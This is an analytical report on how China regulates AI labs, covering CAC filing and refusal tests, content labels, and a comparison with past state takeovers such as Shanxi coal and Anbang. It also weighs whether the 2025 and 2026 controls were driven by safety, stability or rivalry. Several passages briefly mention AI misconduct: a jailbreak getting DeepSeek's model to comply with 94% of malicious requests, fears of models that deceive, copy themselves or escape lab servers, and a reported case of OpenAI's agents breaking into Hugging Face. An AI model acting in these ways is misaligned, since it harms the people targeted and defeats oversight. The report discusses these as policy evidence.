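Before launch, the lab tests the model against the standard or pays another organisation to do it. It sends the results to the provincial office of the CAC, along with its keyword list, test questions, rules for human raters and terms of service. Officials can also question the chatbot themselves. This is the first stage at which they can refuse a model, and they do refuse some. In July 2024 the Financial Times quoted an employee of a Hangzhou AI company who said that its model had failed at the first attempt for unclear reasons, and had passed only after months of guessing and adjusting.

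If the provincial office is satisfied, it passes the file to the CAC in Beijing, which can send it back or give the service a filing number. The lab must then show the model's name and number prominently in the app or on its product page.

The CAC still regulates a chatbot after launch. When the chatbot produces illegal content, the lab has to stop it, correct the model and report it. During an inspection, the lab must explain where its training data came from, how much there was, how people labelled it and how the algorithm works. These are the broadest powers in the procedure because they also cover training, but they apply to companies that provide a service.

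The procedure would be lighter if the lab had built its chatbot on somebody else's model. An app that calls a filed model through an API (a connection that lets one program use another) only has to register with the local office. The CAC can allow this because it has already checked the underlying model, and a correction to that model reaches every app that uses it.

### Labels and companions

Since 1 September 2025, the labelling measures have required providers to label what their models generate. Text, pictures, audio and video must carry a label that people can notice, and the file's metadata must contain a hidden one that identifies the provider. Social media platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label. If it is missing but the user declares the content AI-generated, or the platform detects signs that it is, the platform must warn viewers. A user can ask for a copy without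 the visible label, but the provider must then keep a record for at least six months.

Labels help with Chen's first risk, but a determined propagandist can strip the metadata or use a tool that never added it. Labels also protect ordinary people from fraud, so they are more than a tool of political control.

The rules on human-like companions address a different aspect of social stability. In December 2025, the CAC published draft rules for services that imitate a personality and form an emotional bond with the user. The draft would require a reminder after two hours of continuous use, a person to take over when a user threatens suicide, and extra protection for children and old people. A provider would need a security assessment once it had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

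Most of this addresses loneliness, dependence and self-harm, which worry governments elsewhere too. But the draft also called for training data that matched core socialist values, and a companion that someone confides in every night would be well placed to change their political views. By October 2026 the CAC was listing human-like services separately in its filing notices.

### Approvals and penalties

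The CAC had approved 1,245 generative AI services by 31 October 2026, and local offices had registered another 955 apps, according to the CAC's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The totals were 988 and 598 at the end of June, according to 第一财经's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

Filings were steady, with 120 in May and June and 133 in September and October, while registrations more than tripled, from 68 to 224. Growth is now fastest among apps that use a model the CAC has already approved. This is convenient for the agency because the political behaviour of hundreds of products depends on a smaller number of models.

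The notices count only services that passed, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. But more than a thousand approvals suggest that the CAC is not using filing to keep the industry small. The procedure is more effective at shaping products than at stopping them. A lab that expects its model to be tested on subversion will train it to pass, so the CAC rarely needs to issue an order.

Enforcement became stricter in 2026, mainly because of the labelling requirements and new rules for particular sectors, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). In February the CAC said it had acted against more than 13,000 accounts and removed over 540,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content. These penalties applied to people who posted the content and had little effect on the labs whose models produced it.

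Some cases are about ordinary consumer protection. In January, a People's Daily report on the revised Cybersecurity Law described a Beijing company's app that collected information about users' other apps while running in the background, and asked for unnecessary access to their storage when they uploaded pictures for AI portraits. Officials who enforce rules against such practices are protecting privacy, so their work is little evidence of fear for the party.

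### What censorship does to the models

In a study published in PNAS Nexus in 2026, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating them a hundred times. The questions covered subjects such as events that Chinese censors had removed from social media. DeepSeek refused to answer 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while the GPT and Llama models refused fewer than 3%.

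The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. DeepSeek got 22% wrong, against no more than 10% for any American model. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. It is hard to tell whether such a mistake comes from deliberate training or from the model guessing because filters had removed the person from its data. The differences persisted when the researchers asked in English, which has plenty of uncensored text to train on. This suggests that the labs' own adjustments explain more of the censorship than gaps in the Chinese internet do.

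The study does not isolate the effect of the CAC's rules, because companies might censor themselves anyway. The models it tested are also old by the standards of late 2026. But the pattern is what one would expect from labs that have to pass a refusal test.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result in September 2025, finding that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models it used for comparison. CAISI has an obvious interest in making American models look better, and Wang may well have had this report in mind when complaining of foreign governments that smear other countries' technology with false test reports. But Pan and Xu's academic study makes the finding easier to believe.

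Training a model to be politically safe may also make the code it writes less secure. The American security company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek's R1 to write computer code and changed only the details of who the code was for. Without any politically sensitive detail, 19% of the programs had serious security flaws. When the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike found no sign that DeepSeek had intended this, and suggested that the model had learned to associate such words with something bad. One experiment on one model is thin evidence, and the cause remains a guess.

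### Where content control misses catastrophic risks

The filing system could help against catastrophic risks. It gives the CAC a list of providers, a routine for testing before release and the right to ask how a company trained its model. Labs have also learned to filter huge amounts of training data, and the same methods could remove instructions for growing a dangerous virus. In TC260-003, the committee told providers to pay attention to long-term risks such as AI that deceives people, copies itself or helps make biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test questions or pass rate for these risks.

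The existing pass rates would be too lenient for such a test, because a chatbot can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. This may be tolerable for political content, since a few bad answers will not bring down the party and the CAC can order corrections later. But a single complete and correct answer about weapons could enable an attack if it reached the wrong person.

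A lab can satisfy China's content rules and still release a model that gives dangerous help to anyone who words a request cleverly. CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording a request to get round a model's training. The American comparison models complied with 8%. CAISI tested downloaded copies, which lack any extra filters on DeepSeek's own service. Downloaded copies are the ones that matter for catastrophic risk, because anyone who wants help with an attack can get one.

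A list of 10,000 forbidden words also does little to stop an AI agent that breaks into a server without writing anything offensive. Even for ordinary moderation, the method is becoming outdated. 央广网 reported that at a national cybersecurity event in September 2026, a manager of Baidu's content-moderation business said keyword searches, small screening models and human checks adapted too slowly and handled new cases badly. Baidu sells AI moderation as the replacement, so it benefits from this criticism, but better moderation would still judge content rather than an agent's actions.

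The largest gap is still the exemption for in-house models, because under the content rules the CAC would get no warning if one could escape from the lab's servers. The domestic filing does not cover models for release abroad either, and officials have begun to register those separately.

Some officials and scholars want to close these gaps. Chen called for a platform to monitor AI security and for laws that cover research and development as well as use, according to China Daily. In a People's Daily article of 1 December 2026, Zhang Hongshi, who heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, a provincial research institute, proposed safety requirements from development to retirement, audit trails for high-risk systems and market-entry controls for high-risk applications. Zhang has no power to write the rules, and Chen, who has more influence, does not include runaway AI in his list of risks.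 If Chen's ministry helped to write such a law, fear for the party's rule could lead to inspections in the part of a lab where a dangerous model would first appear, but the inspectors might be looking for political risks.

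## When have safety or stability fears led Beijing to take over an industry before?

Fear of accidents or financial collapse has led the Chinese state to take over private businesses at least twice in the past two decades. From 2008 to 2010, Shanxi province merged its small coal mines, mostly into state groups, after years of mining deaths. In 2018 the insurance regulator seized Anbang, a private insurer with tens of millions of customers. In five other well-known scares, officials closed companies, fined them, reorganised them or wrote new rules, but mostly left them privately owned.

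### Shanxi's coal mines

Shanxi has about a quarter of China's coal. Ng (2009) reported in the South China Morning Post that at least 500 workers died there in 16 major accidents in 2008, and that by the government's figures small mines had four times as many deaths per tonne as large ones. Officials had already tried stricter rules, heavier penalties and prison sentences without success.

The immediate trigger was a disaster at an iron-ore mine, not a coal mine. In September 2008 a reservoir of waste from the mine burst and buried a village. *China halves coal mines*, by Ryan, reports that at least 254 people died and two top provincial officials lost their jobs. Within weeks the province announced that it would cut its coal mines from 2,840 to 1,414 by 2010 to make mining safer, according to Xinhua's *Coal-rich province to boost safety by reducing number of coal mines* (2008). The new governor,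 Wang Jun, had previously run the national work-safety agency.

The 2009 plan worked mainly by setting minimum sizes. Each mine had to produce at least 900,000 tonnes a year and each company at least 3 million (Beijing Review, 2009). Owners below the minimum had to sell or become minority partners of a state-owned company or, in exceptional cases, a very large private one. The economic historian Tim Wright explains that the province gave each big state group its own area, so sellers had only one possible buyer. Owners could take shares or compensation of 1.5 to 2 times what they had paid for the mining right (Lan, 2009, *Consolidating the Coalmines*).

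One owner told Ng that the minimum had been 90,000 tonnes in 2006 and had risen four times since. He had invested to meet it each time. A minimum size becomes a forced sale when the state keeps raising it and decides who may buy, even though it looks like ordinary regulation.

The number of coal companies fell from more than 2,000 to 130, according to Song (2009). Lan gives the ownership of the 1,053 mines that remained in November 2009:

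| Type of owner | Mines | Share |
|---|---|---|
| State | 198 | 19% |
| Private | 294 | 28% |
| Joint stock | 561 | 53% |

These figures don't fit well with the common description of the policy as nationalisation, unless the state controlled most of the joint-stock mines. It probably controlled many. Han (2009), who ran the labour-rights group China Labour Bulletin, cited press reports that state companies were taking 80% of the equity in the merger deals. But Ng also found secret contracts that left the old owner with a majority stake. In the city of Gujiao, eleven private mines formed a single company on paper but continued to operate separately.

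Wright calls safety both a reason and a pretext. Shanxi also wanted to waste less coal and to stop local officials from profiting corruptly from private mines. National leaders believed that only huge state companies could compete abroad, and the 2008 stimulus had given those companies plenty of money. Wright adds that state interests had seized some 4,000 private oil wells in north-west China in the mid-2000s, so the state wanted more private energy assets than just dangerous coal mines. Still, the safety motive seems real, because Shanxi had first spent years trying lighter remedies that failed.

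State ownership improved mine safety unevenly. Wright thinks the policy cut the accident rate very substantially, but his *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record* (2021) dates the national improvement from 2003, well before the mergers, and partly credits economic development and changes in the labour market. Han listed four explosions at state-owned mines in 2004 and 2005 that killed a total of 699 people. In *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths*, Jia and Nie (2017) found that death rates rose when oversight of mines became more local, which they attribute to collusion between inspectors and companies. Their account implies that oversight affects mine safety more than ownership does.

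A former head of Shanxi's mine-safety agency said that the mergers had left a "vacancy in safety supervision", according to *China's Coal Hub Tries to Tackle Issues Unresolved in Earlier Consolidation* (Lu, 2021). Many state companies had taken over the mines only formally, partly because they didn't want to pay for upgrades. Caixin's *Big Coal Companies Still Shroud Miner Deaths* (2011) reported cover-ups of deaths in some of the newly merged companies' pits.

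### The same industry in 2026

Shanxi had another disaster on 22 May 2026, when gas exploded at the Liushenyu mine. At least 82 people died, the most in a Chinese coal-mine gas accident in more than a decade, according to Caixin's *China Mine Blast Exposes Illegal Labor, Untaxed Coal Trade* (2026). The mine was privately owned, according to the BBC's *Anger grows after China's deadliest coal mining disaster in years*. Fortune (2026) reported that it had been on a national list of disaster-prone mines since 2024 and that its blueprints did not match the tunnels rescuers found.

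This time officials responded with enforcement, stopping work at all four of the operator's mines and putting its managers under unspecified "control measures". In July several agencies began a joint campaign against illegal mining, according to Global Times' *China launches multi-agency campaign to crack down on illegal mining* (2026). The same month, investigators opened a corruption case against the top mine-safety official in a major coal region, as ABC News' *China investigates mine-safety official for corruption after deadly gas explosion* (2026) reported.

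In October the mine-safety agency ordered every underground coal mine to install cameras that count the people going in, and systems that work out the mine's real output from its electricity use. The financial site CFi.CN reported that mines must send this data straight to a national platform by the end of March 2027. Analysts it cited expected state companies to gain and small mines to close because of the cost. The government's coal plan to 2030 also raises the barrier to entry and phases out outdated mines, according to *Coal industry optimization to happen by 2030* (闫, 2026). Ownership may therefore shift towards the state again, though more slowly and without an order to sell.

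Officials could use a similar method on AI labs, because training a frontier model also takes a lot of electricity. They could detect a large training run from its power use, but they could not tell from that what the model had learned.

### Anbang

Anbang sold short-term insurance policies that worked much like savings products, and spent heavily on foreign assets such as the Waldorf Astoria hotel in New York. This created a risk that customers would want their money back before the company could sell those assets. City News Service reported that Anbang had nearly 2 trillion yuan (about $310 billion) in assets and more than 35 million clients, and that regulators had been working inside the company since June 2017.

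Chinese regulators took over the insurer Anbang in February 2018, saying it had broken rules in ways that "may seriously endanger the solvency of the company", as quoted in Intelligent Insurer's *China takes full ownership of Anbang*. A state-run bailout fund then put in 60.8 billion yuan and ended up with 98.23% of the shares, according to Caixin's *Quick Take* (2018). Two state-owned companies, the carmaker SAIC and the oil refiner Sinopec, held the rest, so private shareholders had nothing left.

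Taruc's *China finishes Anbang takeover* noted that the government described its ownership as temporary. The takeover ended in February 2020, after Anbang had paid off some 1.5 trillion yuan of risky products. Sources told Caixin (2020) that the regulator wanted to sell stakes of about 20% each in the successor company, Dajia, to a private, a state-owned and a foreign buyer, while the bailout fund would keep around 33% for a transition period. Under that plan, state bodies would still have held more than half of a company that had been almost entirely private.

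The Anbang takeover has other possible explanations. *Why the Chinese Government Now Controls an Iconic New York City Hotel* (Shen, 2018) stresses the regulator's alarm at Anbang's surge of acquisitions, and Beijing was then trying to stop money from leaving the country. Some observers saw a move against a well-connected tycoon, because the founder, Wu Xiaohui, had married a granddaughter of Deng Xiaoping. In May 2018, Wu was sentenced to 18 years for fraud and embezzlement, according to China Economic Review's *Regulator ends two-year takeover of fallen Anbang Insurance*. But officials could have jailed him without spending 60.8 billion yuan on his company, so fear of a collapse better explains the change of ownership, whatever the reason for the prosecution.

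### Closed, restructured or fined

**Peer-to-peer lenders** ran websites that matched savers with borrowers. China had about 5,000 at the peak. One, Ezubao, was a fraud that took more than 50 billion yuan from some 900,000 people. After hundreds of other platforms failed in the summer of 2018, savers travelled to Beijing to protest, and police put them on buses home. Regulators said they were containing financial risk and pushed the platforms to repay their customers and leave the business. By mid-November 2020 none was still operating. The losses and protests are enough to explain the closures, which also removed competitors of the state-owned banks. The state had no reason to buy the platforms, because they consisted mostly of bad loans.

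**Ant Group** runs the payment app Alipay and arranged enormous numbers of small loans, most of them funded by banks. In November 2020, two days before trading was due to start, regulators stopped what would have been the largest share sale in history. They said Ant's business needed tighter financial supervision. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had publicly attacked regulators less than two weeks earlier, and many people took the suspension as punishment. Both explanations are plausible. Ant had become a real risk to the banks, and the timing would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence.

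Ant had to reorganise under the central bank's supervision and later paid a fine of about 7.1 billion yuan. In January 2023 it announced that Jack Ma's voting power would fall from over 50% to about 6%. The state did not take those votes, though a company owned by the city of Hangzhou got 10% of Ant's consumer-lending subsidiary.

**The wider platform crackdown** ran from 2020 to 2022. Its best-known cases, besides Ant, were a $2.8 billion fine on Alibaba for monopolistic practices and a cybersecurity investigation of the ride-hailing company Didi, which had just listed its shares in New York. Officials gave fair competition and data security as their reasons. The Carnegie Endowment also points to Xi's "Common Prosperity" campaign against inequality, the party's hundredth anniversary in 2021 and 8.4% economic growth that year. In the same period, the government wrecked the for-profit tutoring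 industry, worth tens of billions of dollars, but did not take it over.

The party may have worried about business wealth itself. The Council on Geostrategy's *Understanding Xi Jinping's 'reform and opening up'* argues that a Leninist party has to see an unrestrained private sector as a political danger, because money turns into political power. That would explain why officials went after companies that were not failing and had not caused any deaths.

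### Golden shares

The crackdown also made "golden shares" better known. These are small stakes with special rights, and Chinese officials call theirs special management shares. In 2021 a company linked to the CAC bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to name one of its three directors. A state-backed investor had taken a similar stake in a subsidiary of Weibo, the social media company, in 2020. Another had taken 1% of an Alibaba media unit by early 2023.

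These companies carry news, video or public discussion, so control of content is the most likely motive. One director out of three cannot outvote the others, but can hear about a product early and object before launch. At an AI lab, such a director might learn about an in-house model that the filing procedure does not cover.

### Milk and gene-edited babies

In 2008 suppliers were found to have added melamine, an industrial chemical, to watered-down milk to make its protein content look normal. Infant formula made from the milk sickened about 300,000 children, and officials counted six deaths. The worst offender, Sanlu, had been exempt from routine government quality inspections. Local officials kept quiet about the problem during the Beijing Olympics, and a court later jailed a father who had organised other parents, so both fear of unrest and concern for children shaped the response.

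The government ended the inspection exemptions and passed a Food Safety Law in 2009. Courts imposed heavy sentences, and two people were executed. The state-controlled dairy Sanyuan also bought the bankrupt Sanlu's main assets, and a group led by the state food company COFCO bought a fifth of Mengniu, one of the largest dairies. Both deals resemble ordinary purchases of companies in trouble, and the government did not order the rest of the industry to sell.

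The second case is that of He Jiankui, a scientist who announced in November 2018 that he had altered the genes of twin girls as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. He worked at a public university in Shenzhen, though he was on leave, so state ownership of the university had not prevented the experiment. Officials said that he had broken rules and ethical standards. International embarrassment probably mattered as well, because scientists around the world had condemned him. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made it a crime to implant gene-edited embryos, but the state did not take over any laboratories.

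### What separates takeover from control

| Case | Producers | Need for rare talent | Ready state owner | Systemic danger | Challenge by an owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanxi coal | Over 2,000 companies | Low | Yes, state coal groups | Many deaths; vital fuel | Little before the mergers |
| Anbang | One large company | Low | Yes, the bailout fund | High | Possible |
| Peer-to-peer lenders | Thousands | Low | No | Savers' losses and protests | None |
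| Ant and the platforms | A few large companies | High | Only for parts | Payments, lending and data | Open, in Ma's case |
| Dairy | A few big brands, many farms | Low | Yes, in part | Children's health | None |
| Gene editing | One small team | High | Already public, in part | Limited | None |
| Frontier labs, late 2026 | A few large companies and start-ups | Very high | Doubtful | Possibly extreme | Little visible |

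The number of producers doesn't distinguish the industries the state took over from those it didn't. It took over a single insurer and hundreds of mines, but closed thousands of lenders. Having few frontier labs makes them easier to supervise, since officials can call all their heads to one meeting. It would also make a takeover easier to carry out, but not necessarily more likely.

It fits the record better to say that Beijing takes over industries when a new owner is ready and the business relies little on talent. Coal stays in the ground when a mine's owner leaves, and an insurer still owes its policyholders whoever runs it, so a state company could take over mines and insurers even if it ran them badly. A lab's model weights would survive a takeover too, but the next model depends on researchers who might resign or stop trying. China has state AI laboratories and state companies that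 could hold a lab's shares, but none has shown that it could run DeepSeek or Moonshot better than the founders do.

Systemic danger affects the decision to take over less than one might expect. The state took over Anbang but not Ant, which was at least as important to the financial system. Ant was profitable and could carry out the regulators' orders, while Anbang needed public money. In Shanxi's small mines, people had kept dying through several rounds of tighter rules. In both takeovers, officials had concluded that the existing owners could not or would not fix the problem.

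By that test, frontier labs are a long way from takeover. Officials have hardly tried compulsory testing for dangerous abilities, so they cannot claim that it has failed, and a lab's bankruptcy would not leave 35 million savers waiting for their money. The catastrophic case is different because a model that helped someone make a pathogen could do irreversible harm the first time. Officials who believed this would have reason to take over labs without the years of failed regulation that came before the Shanxi mergers. But they could order a lab to stop more quickly than they could buy it.

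An owner who challenges the government seems to endanger his own position more than the company's private status. Jack Ma lost control of Ant, but the state left most of the group in private hands. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek rarely speaks in public and has not provoked officials in this way. Judging by Ant's history, officials might remove a lab founder who defied them but keep the researchers at work. That could still amount to the state absorbing the lab if officials chose the founder's successor.

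### Why two out of seven is not a probability

Two of the seven cases ended in broad state ownership, but a fair sample would have a much lower share. These cases are famous because something dramatic happened in them. A fair sample would also include the food scares, chemical leaks and financial scandals that officials ignored or handled with a fine. Adding industries that the state absorbed for profit would raise the share, but those takeovers are weak evidence of how Beijing responds to fear.

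The count also depends on how the cases are grouped and classified. Ant could be part of the platform crackdown, which would leave six cases, and a strict reader could count the dairy purchases as a partial takeover. The cases are not independent, either. The same financial regulators dealt with Anbang, the peer-to-peer lenders and Ant within about five years, during a long campaign against financial risk. The coal mergers and the milk scandal happened under Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao.

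The risks from AI are also harder for officials to measure than those in any of these earlier cases. Mine inspectors could count deaths, and insurance regulators could compare Anbang's liabilities with its assets. Officials have no comparable way to measure how close a lab is to losing control of a model, so even a government determined to act early would have trouble knowing when to do so.

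## Were the controls placed on AI labs in 2025 and 2026 driven by safety, stability or rivalry?

Rivalry with the United States explains most of the new controls on Chinese AI labs in 2025 and 2026, and the wish for growth explains most of the exceptions. Fear of catastrophe probably shaped a few items in the export controls that Beijing proposed in October 2026. Fear for political or social stability explains very little, because the new controls deal with staff, owners, investors and foreign customers, while the filing and labelling rules already cover what chatbots tell people in China.

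### Four questions to ask of each move

Officials rarely publish their real reasons, so motives have to be inferred. Four questions help:

- *Reason.* What did officials say they were doing? A stated reason is weak evidence, because words are cheap and *anquan* can mean several things. Silence can be more useful. An agency that acts without mentioning safety probably wasn't thinking much about it.
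- *Timing.* What had just happened? A rule that follows an AI accident suggests fear of accidents, and one that follows an order from Washington suggests rivalry. But 2026 was so eventful that almost any date falls close to something.
- *Fit.* If the stated fear were the real one, what would the rule look like, and how close is the actual rule to that?
- *Cost.* What did Beijing give up? A cost counts as evidence only for a motive that the measure actually serves.

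How well a control fits a motive and what the government gives up to impose it deserve more weight than the stated reason and the timing, since officials can choose their words freely and, within limits, their dates. A government that feared losing control of AI would want to test models, including those that labs use only in-house. One that feared for stability would care about what Chinese users see, and one mainly worried about the United States would care about what foreigners can obtain.

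### Travel limits

Everything known about the travel limits comes from press reports with anonymous sources. At the end of February 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Anyone who went anyway was supposed to report their plans first and brief officials afterwards. Reports that DeepSeek employees had given up their passports followed about two weeks later.

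Officials gave no public reason. According to the Journal's sources, they feared that travellers would reveal secrets, or that Washington would have an executive detained as a bargaining chip. Canada had arrested Huawei's finance chief at American request in 2018, so the second fear was plausible. DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025, weeks before the reports, and foreign companies and intelligence services now wanted to meet its engineers.

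Officials need no legal basis to advise people against travelling abroad. To impose a formal ban, they could use the exit and entry law, which lets central government departments stop citizens from leaving if their departure might harm national security, or the secrecy law, which restricts people who handle state secrets. The press reports do not say that officials invoked either law.

The travel limits belong to the third step of control, where the state has a say over a lab's staff. They are consistent with a fear of losing know-how, and they may make safety work slightly harder, because Chinese researchers who miss conferences don't hear what foreign colleagues have learned about testing models. Beijing accepted that loss and some damage to the labs' ability to recruit people who want to travel.

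### Manus

Manus, which makes an AI agent, started in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. In late December, Meta announced that it would buy Manus for a reported price of more than $2 billion. On 8 January 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with the rules on export control, technology exports and overseas investment. In March the Financial Times, citing anonymous sources, reported that officials had told two of Manus's founders not to leave China.

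In a public decision on 27 April 2026, the office in China's planning agency (the NDRC) that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to undo it. Its powers come from review measures that took effect in 2021.

The office said little except that it had acted under the law, and it did not claim that the agent was dangerous. Such a claim would have been hard to defend, because Manus had built its product largely on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, and Meta would not have gained a frontier model that it could not match. A regulator who feared runaway agents would also have restricted what the agent could do, whoever owned it, since changing the buyer does not change the product.

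The veto prevented Americans from acquiring a well-known team and its methods. It also showed other founders that moving to Singapore would not free their companies from Beijing's authority. That warning is the third step of control, because companies that want to sell to foreigners now have reason to seek official consent.

The intervention in Manus was probably the most damaging of these moves for China's own AI industry. Investors fund young companies partly because a large foreign company may buy them, and Beijing made that less likely for every Chinese AI start-up. Some founders may now leave China earlier, before they have built anything that officials would want to keep. Beijing accepted that harm because it was plainly serious about who owns these companies.

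Officials were also reportedly considering controls that went beyond this deal. daily.dev's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms* relays a report that leading start-ups such as Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax would need government approval before taking American money. According to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*, the Financial Times later reported that officials were considering tighter oversight of foreign takeovers, particularly in "agentic AI", Manus's field. Both reports relied on unnamed sources.

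### The national AI fund and DeepSeek

In June 2026 the press reported that the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund was close to joining DeepSeek's first outside funding round, and by August its 0.28% stake appeared in the ownership records. The fund bought its shares by contract, so no regulator had to issue an order. The stake belongs to the fourth step of control, a place inside the company.

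The fund's history suggests that it invested to make China more self-sufficient. Zhang traces its first 60 billion yuan (about $8.2 billion), in early 2025, to the third phase of the state's semiconductor fund, which exists to make China less dependent on foreign chip suppliers. She thinks the AI fund has the same purpose and invests across the industry, from chip design to applications. American critics point out that the earlier chip funds suffered from waste and corruption. Beijing accepted the risk of more waste and corruption in order to become self-sufficient.

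If the fund had wanted to make DeepSeek safer, it would have asked for something like a right to see test results or delay a release. No such request has become public, though investors' agreements are often private. The timing also suggests rivalry. In July, shortly after the first round, officials were discussing restrictions on funding for AI start-ups, according to Reuters reporting summarised in RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026). If Beijing meant to keep American investors out of its best labs, the labs needed money from elsewhere, and state investors put up more than a quarter of DeepSeek's second round.

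### The October 2026 export proposal

On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export control catalogue. Twenty-three are in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The announcement, 商务部 (2026), cites the Foreign Trade Law and the regulations on technology imports and exports. The ministries invited comments until 15 November.

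The catalogue has two parts. Companies may not export a prohibited technology at all, and they need a licence to export a restricted one. The main AI entries in the draft are these:

- *Prohibited:* AI that generates and mutates malicious code, the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and agents built for defence, critical information infrastructure or core government work.
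- *Restricted:* AI that helps find software vulnerabilities, models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities, and the design of some AI and memory chips.

A model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training, and their count is a rough measure of its size. *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) names Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max as models above the limit.

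The trade ministry's spokesperson put safety first in explaining the controls. Xinhua reported that the stated aim was to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. The spokesperson gave the example of technology for generating malicious code, which could be used to attack critical information infrastructure, the defence industry or core government systems, and could do harm if "non-state actors or malicious entities" obtained it. In iFeng's version of the interview, the spokesperson also mentioned AI's "inherent and derivative" risks (内生和衍生风险), which are two of the three classes in TC260's safety framework. The ministry was therefore using the framework's vocabulary, although it has no special responsibility for AI safety.

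State media were more open about rivalry as a motive. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) cited analysts who wanted to prevent "the outflow of core technologies", and trade professor Cui Fan, who said the catalogue would stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" the most advanced ones. Another analyst quoted there praised the catalogue as a measure against proliferation. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) said the draft would limit transfers of tools that Beijing regards as vital to national security and to competition with Washington.

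On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using two of Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a restriction it later lifted. By the end of that month, Chinese officials had begun closed-door talks on restricting foreign access to China's own best models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so that incident cannot have started the talks, though it may have affected what went into the draft.

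Only anonymous accounts describe what officials wanted from the talks. According to Financial Times sources cited in OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, the commerce ministry had asked Alibaba, ByteDance, Zhipu and others how to keep the West from acquiring advanced technology and star start-ups. RANE adds that officials spoke of making it an offence under the National Security Law to leak Chinese model technology. Neither account mentions fear that a model might escape control.

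There is also a precedent from August 2020, when the commerce ministry added AI items to the catalogue for the first time, according to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*. Three weeks earlier, Donald Trump had ordered a ban on transactions with ByteDance. One of the new items was technology for recommending content to individual users, which TikTok depends on. The change gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok's algorithm and had no obvious connection with preventing accidents.

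### What a rule against dangerous capabilities would look like

Suppose the ministry's main aim had been to stop dangerous abilities from spreading. It would have had to decide which models are dangerous, who might misuse them and how those people could get hold of them. The resulting rule would have differed from the draft in most respects:

| | A rule against the spread of dangerous abilities | The October draft |
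|---|---|---|
| What brings a model under control | Poor results in tests, for example of hacking or help with pathogens | Mostly size or a leading position, though some entries name hacking techniques |
| Publishing the weights | The strictest control, because nobody can recall a copy | A licence that officials grant automatically |
| Use over the internet | Allowed, with checks on users and a duty to cut off attackers | Outside the controls |
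| Users inside China | The same tests and limits | Not covered |
| Older technology | Controlled for as long as it is dangerous | Removed once it is no longer advanced |

The draft sets different rules for three ways of using a Chinese model with more than 2 trillion parameters. Access through websites, apps and APIs is exempt, so the draft does not affect a criminal abroad who uses the lab's website for help breaking into hospitals. If he doesn't want the lab to see what he is doing, he can wait until it publishes the weights and download them. The lab needs a licence to publish, but receives it automatically. The third way is to run an unpublished model on one's own servers, as a German carmaker might want to do. This is the only one of the three for which the lab must apply for a licence that officials might refuse.

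There is a reasonable safety argument for exempting online services, because a lab that runs its own model can watch for attacks and cut off users, which it can't do once the weights are on someone else's computer. But the draft doesn't require labs to monitor anything. Washington's June order to Anthropic also shows that a government worried about a model's abilities can restrict its online use.

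If online access is acceptable because the lab can withdraw it, publishing the weights should be the main worry. TC260 had warned about altered copies of open models only a month earlier. Yet according to 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), the draft leaves out models that are already open and promises automatic licences for those that labs open in future. The ministry described the effect as "即报即出", roughly meaning that a lab can export as soon as it has reported.

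According to the Financial Times, officials in July had discussed limiting foreigners' ability to download model weights. This measure would have come closest to a real control on dangerous capabilities, though its reported purpose was to stop the West from acquiring Chinese technology. By October the proposal had become an automatic licence. The ministry says it listened to the main companies before publishing the draft, several of which depend on open models for their reputation abroad.

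Commerce officials had their own reasons to go easy on open models. 羊城派's *商务部：中国的人工智能大模型全球累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) reported that on 18 September, four weeks before the draft, an assistant commerce minister, Zhang Li, announced that people around the world had downloaded Chinese models more than 10 billion times. Zhang presented this as a Chinese contribution to the world, along with solar panels and wind turbines. Officials who promote these downloads as a contribution will not readily treat further downloads as a threat.

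The rule for removing technologies is perhaps the clearest sign of the catalogue's purpose. The spokesperson promised to remove items promptly when they were "not advanced or backward" (不先进或落后). This makes sense for protecting a lead, which is gone once others have caught up. It makes less sense for restricting dangerous knowledge. Old hacking tools lose some of their power as defenders patch the flaws they exploit, but instructions for making a pathogen more infectious stay dangerous for a long time.

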